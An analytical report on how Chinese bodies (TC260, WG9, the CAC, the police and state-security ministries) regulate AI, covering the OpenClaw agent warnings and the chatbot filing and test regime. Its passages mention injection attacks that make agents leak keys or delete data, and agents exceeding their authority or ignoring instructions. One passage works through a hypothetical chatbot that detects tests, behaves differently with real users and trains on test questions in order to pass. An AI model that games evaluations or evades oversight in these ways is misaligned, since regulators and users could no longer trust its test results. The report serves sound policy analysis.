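- Wei Kai is from CAICT, which tests models. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to the risks in its AI safety benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark.
- Sheng Xiaobao is from the Third Research Institute of the police ministry, whose engineers work on network security and policing technology.
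- Hou Yuanwei is from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which looks for weaknesses in computer products and has ties to the Ministry of State Security.

Three of the four work for organisations whose main business is cybersecurity or policing, but their employers' business is an imperfect guide to what they care about. After TC260 published the first version of its Framework in 2024, a researcher at the evaluation centre wrote a commentary highlighting its provisions on loss of human control, value alignment and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

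WG9 has grown quickly. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its second plenary meeting in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

### The AI Safety Standards System

TC260 had planned its AI standards before WG9 existed. In January 2025 it published a draft called the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which set out the standards needed to put the Framework into practice. The public had until 21 February to comment.

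The committee arranged the map around the Framework's risk categories, as described in SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). Three concern the AI system itself:

- models and algorithms
- data
- the surrounding computer system

The other four concern what happens when people use it:

- network security
- physical security
- "cognitive" security, which includes the effect of AI on what people see and believe
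- ethics

At the time, TC260 had published 12 recommended AI standards, one technical document and three guides. It was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another guide. Concordia AI found that some of the standards approved or in development covered the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. For loss of control, alignment, agents and guardrails (software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions), the committee had only indicated plans. It proposed a guide to building guardrails as a response to loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

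SESEC's count of published and unfinished documents and Concordia AI's count of current and future standards on the map both come to 24, so the plans for loss of control were probably further from a usable text than the rest. This fits the prediction that a cybersecurity committee will turn first to familiar risks, but the shortage of reliable alignment tests could also explain it.

No new version of the map had appeared by April 2026, although TC260 had updated the Framework in September 2025. WG9 discussed a new standards system at its first meeting. Because the map was now out of date, Concordia AI thought revising it might be among the group's first tasks. A new version would also make it clearer which standards WG9 meant to develop.

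### The priorities for 2026

On 4 April 2026 TC260 published six priorities for its AI work that year. The table sorts them by the four concerns that anquan covers in AI policy, namely content, data, networks and model behaviour. TC260 did not group them this way, and some priorities fit more than one concern.

| Priority | Closest concern |
|---|---|
| AI data security and personal information | Data |
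| Human-like companion services | Content and data, plus emotional dependence |
| Agent safety | Networks and data, with some model behaviour |
| Guardrails | Content or model behaviour, depending on what the guardrails check |
| Classification and grading of AI applications | Potentially all four |
| Maturity of organisations' safety capabilities | Potentially all four |

Data security is the only one of the four with its own priority. Model behaviour doesn't have one. Content security doesn't either, so the list gives little support to the idea that TC260 now treats AI safety mainly as censorship. The committee seems to have shifted its attention towards what AI applications do.

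WG9 is preparing a mandatory standard on companion services to accompany the CAC's measures on those services. The proposal has a basic and an enhanced level, and still concentrates on data security, content safety and risk management. Participants also argued over users' excessive reliance on AI, how to protect children, and controls for deleting a chatbot's memories. According to SESEC, WG9's leaders expect approval in April 2027, about nine months after the measures took effect. Until then, companies have to follow the measures without the standard that is supposed to explain them in technical terms.

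WG9's first agenda was more practical than Zhou's remarks about frontier risks. It included government use of large models, AI services that write code, training data, detection of AI-generated content and protection of minors. None of the titles on the agenda mentions alignment, deception or loss of control.

A standard's title can be misleading, because a standard on "agent security" could include a test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop. TC260 also works on more than networks and data. It asked developers and users to manage AI's relationship with people, society and nature in a draft guide on the ethics of AI applications, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. But language that broad would be hard to turn into a test.

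### Agent safety, from report to mandatory standard

Agents became urgent for TC260 in early 2026, when the agent program OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. In mid-March CNCERT warned of malicious plug-ins, known software flaws, and injection attacks that could make OpenClaw leak data. It also warned that the program could misinterpret what its user wanted, which can do harm even without an attacker.

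TC260's secretariat released a research report on AI agents at the committee's 31 March meeting, along with reports on smart driving, industrial robots, 6G and satellite networks. The 90-page agent report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats with countermeasures for each. AI Safety in China found that the report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread through connected systems. But the countermeasures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The report recommends eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework comes first, and others would cover testing, connections between agents and groups of agents working together.

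On the same day, TC260 began a two-week consultation on a practice guide for people and organisations that use agents. It issued the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The guide covers agents from assessment to retirement. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists the main steps as assessing security before use, hardening the system against attack before deployment, strictly controlling permissions throughout, and securely erasing the data at the end.

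A security engineer would give much the same advice about a new company database. The guide also relies on familiar laws. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on network data. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) records that TC260 released another guide for comment at the end of July, on the security of agents' interactions.

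TC260's data security group, WG8, has proposed its own standard for agents. Under it, a system would check an agent's authority whenever the agent retrieved data, used a tool or wrote to its long-term memory. An agent's summary of data would get the same protection as the original. For high-impact uses, such as those involving critical infrastructure, people might have to verify an action twice before it went ahead. Although the proposal is formally about data, these checks would also limit what an agent could do if it started to go wrong.

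The mandatory standard has the widest scope. It would cover agents that use software tools to carry out tasks, whether they run on a phone, on a computer or in the cloud. The CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, is leading the drafting with CESI and CNCERT. According to SESEC, the proposal includes rules on identity, permissions, tools, data and activity logs. It also covers human intervention in high-risk operations, blocking abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature and that early binding rules might hold back innovation.

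Despite the objections, the Standardization Administration of China ordered the agent standard on 27 June, listing it first among 29 mandatory standards in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). Others on the list cover heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The drafters have 18 months, until about the end of 2027. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 for which the administration also ordered an English version, probably because it wants foreign companies to follow the standard or other countries to adopt it.

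The stages overlapped a good deal. WG9 had draft requirements for agents on its agenda in the same week that the research report came out, and the mandatory project won approval four days before the practice guide appeared. TC260 decided to regulate agents without waiting for the research, though the report could inform the standard.

### Access control and frontier risks

The agent documents give some support to the view that a cybersecurity committee turns AI risks into questions of access and data handling. The July guide fits this view well, and the background of the mandatory standard's lead drafter also lends it support. In a separate proposal to an international internet standards body, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026, all from China Mobile) sets out 55 metrics for agent security. Its methods include static and dynamic evaluation and tests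 in which attackers try to defeat an agent's defences.

Access control also helps when a model misbehaves. An agent with no permission to send money cannot send it, whether the attempt comes from a hacker or from the agent's own faulty plan. After OpenClaw, almost any regulator might have started with permissions. MIIT, which does not report to the CAC, issued its own early warning about risky versions of the program in February.

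A standard can require a shutdown button without testing whether a model would try to get around it. To test that, an evaluator would have to give an agent a task, a reason to keep going and a way to interfere with the shutdown, then see what it did. SESEC's summary of the mandatory standard mentions emergency shutdown but no such test. The final text could still include one, since the drafters have until late 2027.

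Zhou's appointment makes such tests somewhat more likely, because his laboratory studies these failures. But frontier risks were in TC260's plans by January 2025, more than a year before he became chair, so his appointment can't be the reason they were included. Interest in agents' behaviour also came from outside AI laboratories. At the March meeting, Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for his role in creating the Great Firewall, gave a talk on an "insurance-like" way to constrain how agents behave.

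The 2026 priorities are a poor measure of Zhou's influence because TC260 published them only 15 days after announcing his group. His formal power is also limited, since a CAC official chairs the parent committee, the CAC proposed the agent standard, and the Standardization Administration decides which projects go ahead. Zhou probably has more influence over the revised standards system and the tests in individual standards.

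Zhou's influence may show most clearly in any standard WG9 writes for guardrails. The standard could cover the filters Chinese companies already use to catch forbidden text, or it could cover software that monitors an agent's actions and intervenes when they become dangerous. AgentDoG, from Zhou's laboratory, already does the monitoring, so WG9 could build on it.

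## How police and state-security bodies entered AI safety

The police ministry (MPS) and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) both got involved in AI without needing an AI law. The MPS used its authority over computer systems, which is older than the CAC. The MSS got involved through its counter-intelligence work, about which it publishes much less than the MPS does about its own.

### Graded protection of computer systems

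In February 1994, two months before China's first full connection to the internet, the State Council put the MPS in charge of protecting the country's computer systems. Its regulation gave the MSS a supporting role and called for protecting each system according to its importance. The police still run the resulting scheme, called graded protection.

Under China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme, operators assign each of their systems to one of five levels, based on the harm a failure or leak would cause. Harm to a few customers puts a system at a low level, while serious harm to public order, or any harm to national security, puts it at level 3 or above. Operators must register systems at level 2 or above with the police, and at level 3 they must also have the system tested every year. The Cybersecurity Law made the scheme a statutory duty for network operators in 2017, and new standards extended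 it to cloud computing and industrial control systems in 2019.

An AI company runs networks, so its servers fall under the scheme even though nobody designed the scheme for AI. Testers check things like access controls, activity logs and defences against intruders. These checks matter a great deal if someone tries to steal a model's weights. They reveal little about how the model behaves, and a level 3 system could pass every test while running a chatbot that deceives its evaluators.

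### Police powers over online services

In November 2018 the MPS and the CAC jointly issued rules on assessing online services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". The CAC later used the same wording to decide which algorithms and chatbots companies had to file. The 2018 rules cover forums, chat groups, live streaming and similar services. A company must assess its own service at launch, and again if a new technology greatly changes the service's power to sway opinion, if user numbers jump, or if illegal material spreads despite the company's controls. The company sends its report to both the local police and the local cyberspace office.

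The company must show how it verifies users' identities, keeps logs and helps the police and state-security bodies with data. It must also describe its safeguards against social mobilisation getting out of control. Officials now use the Chinese term for this, *shikong* (失控), for AI that escapes human control, but in 2018 the concern was people organising online.

The police were already the CAC's partners when it began to write AI rules. The MPS co-signed the provisions on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and the 2023 measures on generative AI. The MSS signed none of the three. Under the deep synthesis provisions, the police can inspect providers within their remit and join other regulators in ordering a risky service to stop registering new users. Under the generative AI measures, they handle breaches that amount to public-order offences or crimes. Fraudsters can use voice cloning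 and face-swapping, which gives the police a reason to care about AI apart from political speech.

The ministry also has its own engineers. Its Third Research Institute, which holds a vice-chair in TC260's AI group, has long tested computer security products. Until July 2023, companies needed a police licence based on such tests to sell a firewall in China. That background probably affects what the institute proposes for AI standards, though this is an inference from its usual work because the discussions are mostly private. The ministry's 2026 draft law on cybercrime might expand its powers, but a draft does not bind AI companies.

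### State security and the evaluation centre

The documented powers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) come from laws other than the main AI rules, which give it no power to approve or test a model. It investigates espionage, which since July 2023 has legally included cyberattacks by foreign spy organisations on critical information infrastructure, such as the computer systems behind power grids and banks. Network operators must give it technical help when it asks.

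The MSS also takes part in the cybersecurity reviews that the CAC coordinates. These cover some purchases of network products by infrastructure operators and some activities of large online platforms. In July 2021, MSS and MPS officials joined the CAC on site at the ride-hailing company Didi for such a review. An electricity company that wanted to buy an AI product could face the same kind of review if the product might affect national security.

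The ministry's connection to AI testing is harder to document. It runs through the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which presents itself as a national testing body and also has a vice-chair in TC260's AI group. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, concluded in 2017 that the MSS ran the centre's public database of software flaws and probably delayed publishing some that were useful for spying. If so, the ministry has an interest in exploiting flaws as well as in getting them fixed, but that doesn't establish that it tells the centre's staff what to say about AI standards.

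People close to the security agencies have also written about dangers beyond ordinary cybersecurity. The evaluation centre oversees a journal, *China Information Security*, which published several commentaries on the first version of TC260's Framework. Concordia AI reports that in one of them, experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In a December 2024 essay, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, recommended preventing the misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons and making models easier to interpret, but did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

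### AI in the party's security plans

The party leadership made AI a national security subject in stages. The AI clause that Sheehan examined is from the July 2024 decision of a party meeting known as the Third Plenum. It appears in a passage on public safety, within the chapter on modernising the national security system. Sheehan's public-safety reading is compatible with a national-security one, because the party treats public safety as part of national security. The decision discusses generative AI in the chapter on culture, under internet governance. The leaders could have put the two passages together if they had thought of AI safety mainly as content control.

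In February 2025, a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005, listed AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held a study session on public security. According to Concordia AI, the Politburo grouped AI risks with disasters, workplace accidents and unsafe food, and called for action before harm occurs.

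In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he also wanted self-reliance and a focus on applications.

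The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in this direction. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the party's Central Committee listed AI, networks, data, biology and the deep sea among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. In June 2026, an essay in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, called AI a key variable for national security.

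Neither the plenum decision nor the published account of the April session assigned AI to the police or the MSS. But China's cybersecurity bodies already handled monitoring, warning and emergency response for hacking. When a new kind of AI product caused alarm in early 2026, they had the staff and channels to respond within weeks.

### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users install on a computer and instruct in ordinary language. It can read files, send emails and run other programs, so users often give it extensive permissions. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster" and called running it "raising a lobster". Six official responses to OpenClaw followed between early February and the end of March.

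| Date in 2026 | Body | Main concerns or advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT | Weak security settings that could lead to attacks and data leaks |
| 10 March | CNCERT, under the CAC | Hidden commands in web pages, misread instructions, malicious plugins, known software flaws |
| 13 March | A notification centre under the MPS | Poor design, unsafe default settings, software flaws, malicious plugins, uncontrollable behaviour |
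| 17 March | MSS | Hijacked computers, stolen data, false posts, unrepaired flaws |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers |
| 31 March | TC260 | Draft guide to using agents safely, open for comment until mid-April |

According to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, MIIT asked organisations to check whether their copies of OpenClaw could be reached from the public internet and to strengthen identity checks and access controls, but it did not ban the program.

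A month later, CNCERT issued an alert warning that an injection attack could make the OpenClaw agent reveal system keys, and that a misread instruction could lead it to delete emails or important business data (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity agency warns of risks in OpenClaw AI agent software*).

The police centre gave the most detailed account. It counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations reachable over the internet, about 23,000 of them in China, according to CRNTT's *中國發布OpenClaw安全風險預警*. By default, the program accepted connections from any outside address and required no login for remote access. The centre listed 82 recently disclosed flaws, 12 of them in the most severe class, and found malicious code in 336 of the 3,016 plugins it analysed.

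The last of the five risks on the police cybersecurity centre's list was that the agents' behaviour was "uncontrollable". They could exceed their authority and ignore their users' instructions, and might then delete data or take over a device. This is close to what alignment researchers study, but the centre attributed it to a failure of permission control and introduced all five risks as weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

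The MSS published its advice on OpenClaw as a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Concordia AI's account of the manual emphasises the danger that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. NOWnews' *科技圈瘋養龍蝦、輝達推NemoClaw！中國國安部發「安全養殖手冊」* reports that the ministry warned of four risks: remote control of the computer, data theft, misinformation spread by an attacker who takes over an agent that can post on social media, and software flaws that nobody is repairing. To make OpenClaw a law-abiding "digital employee", the ministry told users to limit its permissions, encrypt sensitive data, keep logs and run it in an isolated environment.

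The official response to OpenClaw, an agent that might ignore orders, was mostly to restrict what it could access. The joint guidelines of 22 March took the same approach, advising individuals to install the agent on a separate device or virtual machine, without administrator rights, and to keep sensitive personal data away from it, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026).

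One official, Liu Liehong, did talk about the agent's character, saying that a well-built agent should be "an honest risk communicator" as well as a capable assistant. Liu heads the National Data Administration, which is part of the economic planning system and does not issue cybersecurity alerts.

### Whether the warnings fitted the faults

Between 27 January and 1 February, security researchers found more than 230 malicious OpenClaw plugins posing as tools such as cryptocurrency trading systems, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC), described a critical weakness that could let a malicious website take over a developer's agent without the developer doing anything.

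The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) also treated agents like OpenClaw as a cybersecurity problem, so the approach was not unique to China. But the Singaporean and Australian warnings came from cybersecurity bodies too, so they can't show whether another kind of agency would have seen the problem differently.

The approach fits less well when the agent gets something wrong. NOWnews mentions reports from China of wrongly deleted emails and privacy leaks. If a user asks an agent to clear out old newsletters and it also deletes unpaid invoices, there may be no software flaw to repair or malicious plugin to remove. Tighter permissions and a backup would limit the damage, but finding out how often the agent misreads instructions requires giving it many tasks and counting the failures.

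CAICT was collecting some of these figures at about the same time. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that agents running on users' devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Testing whether agents refuse such tasks is different from measuring how often they misread ordinary instructions.

The security bodies therefore noticed the behavioural problem and described it in public, then responded with the kind of advice they already knew how to give. That advice was sensible for people who had already installed the software, and an emergency alert is not suited to setting out a research agenda. The alerts are better evidence of how these bodies respond under time pressure than of what they would put in a permanent standard.

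### Chen Yixin on American models

In an April 2025 essay for the party journal *Qiushi*, state security minister Chen Yixin had already called AI's growth "explosive" and asked for stronger risk assessment to keep the technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI read the slogan as a sign of concern about loss of control, but that seems to read too much into it, given the older meaning Sheehan found.

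Chen set out a much fuller view on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. The article lists six risks in this order:

- hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts against China's political system
- AI that makes cyberattacks easier
- espionage and data leaks
- foreign technology monopolies and export controls
- disruption of social governance, including opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions
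- changes in warfare

On cyberattacks, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it faster to find software flaws and write malicious code. Chen considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that the minister neither accused anyone of using either model against China nor mentioned China's own offensive operations.

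Western governments share the concern about cyberattacks. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. But this concern is about misuse, and alignment research would do little to address it, because a model that faithfully carried out a hostile intelligence service's instructions would be what Chen feared.

The article also covers OpenClaw, under espionage and leaks. Chen mentioned remote control of devices and exposure of users' information, but not agents ignoring instructions, which the police had warned about six months earlier. Agence France-Presse observed that the minister did not discuss existential risks or any need to slow development. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that Chen saw the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological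 sovereignty and foreign threats.

Other Chinese officials discussed models escaping control in the same month. According to Outlook India, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems. The day after Chen's article came out, the CAC released a new version of the Framework that treats loss of control as a core risk. An intelligence minister can be expected to write about foreign enemies, so the article is weak evidence of the whole government's priorities. It does suggest that the MSS, when it sets its own priorities, ranks a model's unintended behaviour well below what adversaries might do with it.

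The minister also wanted changes at home, which China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists as closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, faster legislation and a platform for supervising AI security. According to Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen proposed regular guidance for companies and government departments on preventing risks. The MSS had already issued similar guidance for OpenClaw. Caixin linked the article to the five-year plan's national security reforms, which gives the proposals some official backing. The supervision platform could matter most for the ministry's position. If the MSS helped run it, the ministry would gain a regular role in overseeing AI, which the main AI rules have so far not given it.

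## What an AI service must pass before and after launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public deals mainly with the CAC and its local offices. To prepare, it runs a test that TC260 designed, with fixed sample sizes and pass marks. Suppose a Shanghai company has trained its own model and wants to launch it as Lantern, a general-purpose chatbot that answers in text.

### From self-assessment to the public list

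A general chatbot can sway public opinion, so the company has to assess Lantern's safety and file it with the CAC. The CAC calls this filing rather than licensing, but the difference is small in practice because, as the China Media Project points out, a company must complete the process before it can legally launch any model in China.

| Step | What the company does | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
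| Algorithm filing | Describes its algorithm and submits its own assessment | The CAC |
| Safety self-assessment | Tests samples of its training data and of Lantern's answers | The company and any assessor it hires |
| Local review | Submits its assessment report, keyword library and test questions | Shanghai's cyberspace office |
| Central review | Waits for the national CAC to complete the filing | The national CAC |
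| Listing | Displays the model's name and filing number | The public |
| Labelling | Marks AI-generated content, visibly and in file metadata | Users and online platforms |
| Monitoring | Checks what users type and handles complaints | The company's monitoring staff |
| Incident reporting | Reports serious incidents, usually within four hours | Shanghai's cyberspace office |

AI Safety in China reports that companies must submit their blocked words and test questions to the Shanghai officials. The officials can also repeat the tests, since TC260 wrote its text partly as a reference for regulators. But TC260 does not tell companies to hand over the model's weights or training data, so officials depend heavily on the company's own account of how it built the model.

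By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Companies that build an app or feature on somebody else's filed model only have to register it with the local office, and local offices had registered 955 of these. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It therefore grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

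### The 31 listed risks

The self-assessment follows TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a recommended national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. Some companies that must pass the assessment helped write its requirements. Baidu and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei worked on both texts, as did the police ministry's Third Research Institute, and DeepSeek worked on the second.

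Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, false and harmful information, other content banned by law |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
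| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content |

The first group has a political-sounding heading, but it also covers material that regulators elsewhere would want to keep out of a chatbot, such as terrorist propaganda. Its scope depends on who interprets it. In sample questions examined by the China Media Project, human rights advocacy could count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art could count as extremism. The CAC has not made these questions binding, but one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped produce them, so they are good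 evidence of how a careful company would read the list.

None of the 31 risks covers how a model behaves when it isn't monitored, or whether it obeys an order to stop. The list also leaves out weapons and malware, although an official could probably treat instructions for either as content banned by law.

### Training data, keywords and question banks

The company starts with its data. Before collecting from a website or other source, it checks a random sample, and it must not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which in practice means it contains any of the first 29 risks. It checks again after collecting. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but neither text gives a ratio. It then filters the remaining data and tests samples of the result.

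The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 keywords and be updated weekly. It must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the "core socialist values" group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It does not have to cover the other 14 risks.

To test the service's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions and updates them monthly. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

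It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when Lantern refuses to answer. The first contains questions that Lantern should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks. The second contains questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The second bank is meant to stop companies from making a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject. But it measures only whether Lantern refuses, so reciting the official position would count as answering.

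### Lantern's results

The pass marks below are from the 2025 standard, and Lantern's results are invented.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed | Lantern's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 | 128 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean | 2% of the sample | 1.7% |
| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 | 90% clean | 100 | 87 |
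| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 | 90% clean | 100 | 59 |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered | 12 |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused | 21 |

Lantern fails the last test because it refused 7% of the questions it should have answered. The company would have to reduce these refusals and test Lantern again.

A model may give bad answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. This is stricter than it sounds because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the mark applies to what the model produces before any filter removes or replaces it. So a company can't pass by putting a strict filter on a model it hasn't trained to avoid bad answers.

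But the risks don't have separate pass marks. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern incitement to subversion, which is the minimum. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and Lantern could fail them all and still be allowed 75 other failures. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of that test's 500 questions are about subversion, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and Lantern is allowed to answer up to 15 that it should refuse. Officials who noticed the pattern would be unlikely to accept it, even though Lantern had met both thresholds.

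Suppose Lantern can detect when it is being tested. It answers all 1,000 questions flawlessly and refuses what it should, but behaves differently with real users. It would pass with a perfect score, because the company does not have to compare Lantern's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Some lies would count as failures under "false and harmful information" or gross inaccuracy, if the tester recognised them. Hiding an ability or pretending to follow an instruction would not fall under either category.

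A company can also game the test in a more ordinary way, by training its model on the test questions. It writes the questions itself, and the Standardization Administration of China suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The standard does not require the company to keep its training questions out of the final test.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

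The 31 risks and the main pass marks stayed the same. Most of the changes are to how companies run the test and to their other duties.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of answers | Three samples of 1,000, checked by hand, by keyword and by classification model | Two samples of 1,000, checked by hand and by software |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items in all | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images |
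| Question banks | No rule on languages or media | Every language and medium the service supports |
| Services built on another company's model | Only a filed model | No such rule |
| Users who enter forbidden text | Suspension or similar after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets and announces a limit |
| Chips and other computing supplies | Assess the security of supply | No such rule |
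| Back doors in the model | No specific rule | Regular checks |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rule | Filters, logs and updates |
| Signatures on an in-house assessment | At least three people in charge, with some doubling up allowed | No such rule |
| Long-term risks | One sentence of general advice | Nothing |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem. For example, the test no longer includes the rule about filed models, but local offices still register only apps that use a filed model.

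The standard is formally less strict than TC260-003 in one respect. Only the 5% limit on bad sources and the 90% mark for answers are in its main text. The other pass marks, the size of the question banks and the list of risks are in appendices marked "for reference". TC260-003 had the list of risks in a binding appendix and the other pass marks in its main text, though it only recommended the sizes of the keyword library and the main question bank. The change probably makes little difference to Lantern's company, since AI Safety in China reports that companies treat even the recommended standard as a requirement when they file.

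One of two related standards released on the same day covers the people and software that label data. When a company fine-tunes a model, it must have at least 200 safety examples for each of 31 risks, or at least 6,200 in total. AI Safety in China notes that the final standard cut the minimum share of safety examples in all labelled data to 3%, from 30% in the draft. For a company with a very large set of labelled data, 30% would have been far more than 6,200 examples.

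TC260's 2024 sentence on long-term risks mentioned AI that deceives people, copies itself, modifies itself, or helps people make malware and biological or chemical weapons. Both the first draft and the final text of the standard left the sentence out, and neither added a test in its place.

Vagueness may be an innocent reason for the omission, but it doesn't fully explain it. The 2025 standard pairs its requirements with a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance, and a duty to "pay close attention" to something is hard to fit into that format. But TC260 kept other vague duties. Assessors still have to decide whether a company has combined foreign and domestic data "reasonably" and whether it has shown that using AI in a given field is necessary.

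Ignorance doesn't explain it well either. Soon after the standard came out, researchers at Fudan University reported that more capable models were more likely to behave better when they recognised a test. Yang Min, a dean at Fudan, led the project. He is very probably the Yang Min listed among the main drafters of both texts, since Fudan is also a drafting organisation. Geng Hong of Fudan, another likely drafter, co-wrote *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which calls on Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks. The paper treats the standard's numerical pass marks as a useful precedent. If regulators can set a minimum for clean answers, they could also set a limit on dangerous capabilities.

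### Labels, monitoring and incident reports

Once Lantern is public, its company has to label the content it generates. The deep synthesis rules made some labels compulsory in January 2023, and TC260 suggested labelling methods in a practice guide that August. The CAC and its partners then extended the duty and set out the details in measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. A visible label, such as a line reading "generated by AI", shows people that the material is AI-generated, and a hidden label in the file's metadata lets other companies' software recognise it. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that more than 30 companies in a Shanghai alliance have been testing whether they can read each other's hidden labels.

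The company must also monitor what users type, using keywords and classification models, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. These staff follow national policy, analyse complaints and improve the answers. The company must also look for injection attacks and attempts to steal data. Because of the monitoring, Lantern's users have less privacy from its maker than they might expect from the rules on personal data.

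CAC measures issued in September 2025 require most network operators to report serious incidents, meaning those of at least the third of four severity levels, to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure and central government bodies follow different rules.

TC260 issued a non-binding guide to handling generative AI incidents in the same month. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* dates its adoption to 15 September, a week before TC260 published it. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide has ten categories of incident, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues trace these categories to an existing national standard. Under the guide, companies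 grade each incident by the importance of the service and data, the business loss and the harm to society.

According to Mondaq, a serious breach of "core socialist values" and a large data leak both count as at least "significant" incidents, the third level. The company must tell the authorities immediately if such incidents happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. If a fault exposed the chat histories of 12,000 Lantern users, the company would have to report it at once. It would have to do the same if Lantern produced political statements that seriously breached these values five times within 24 hours, even if only five people saw them.

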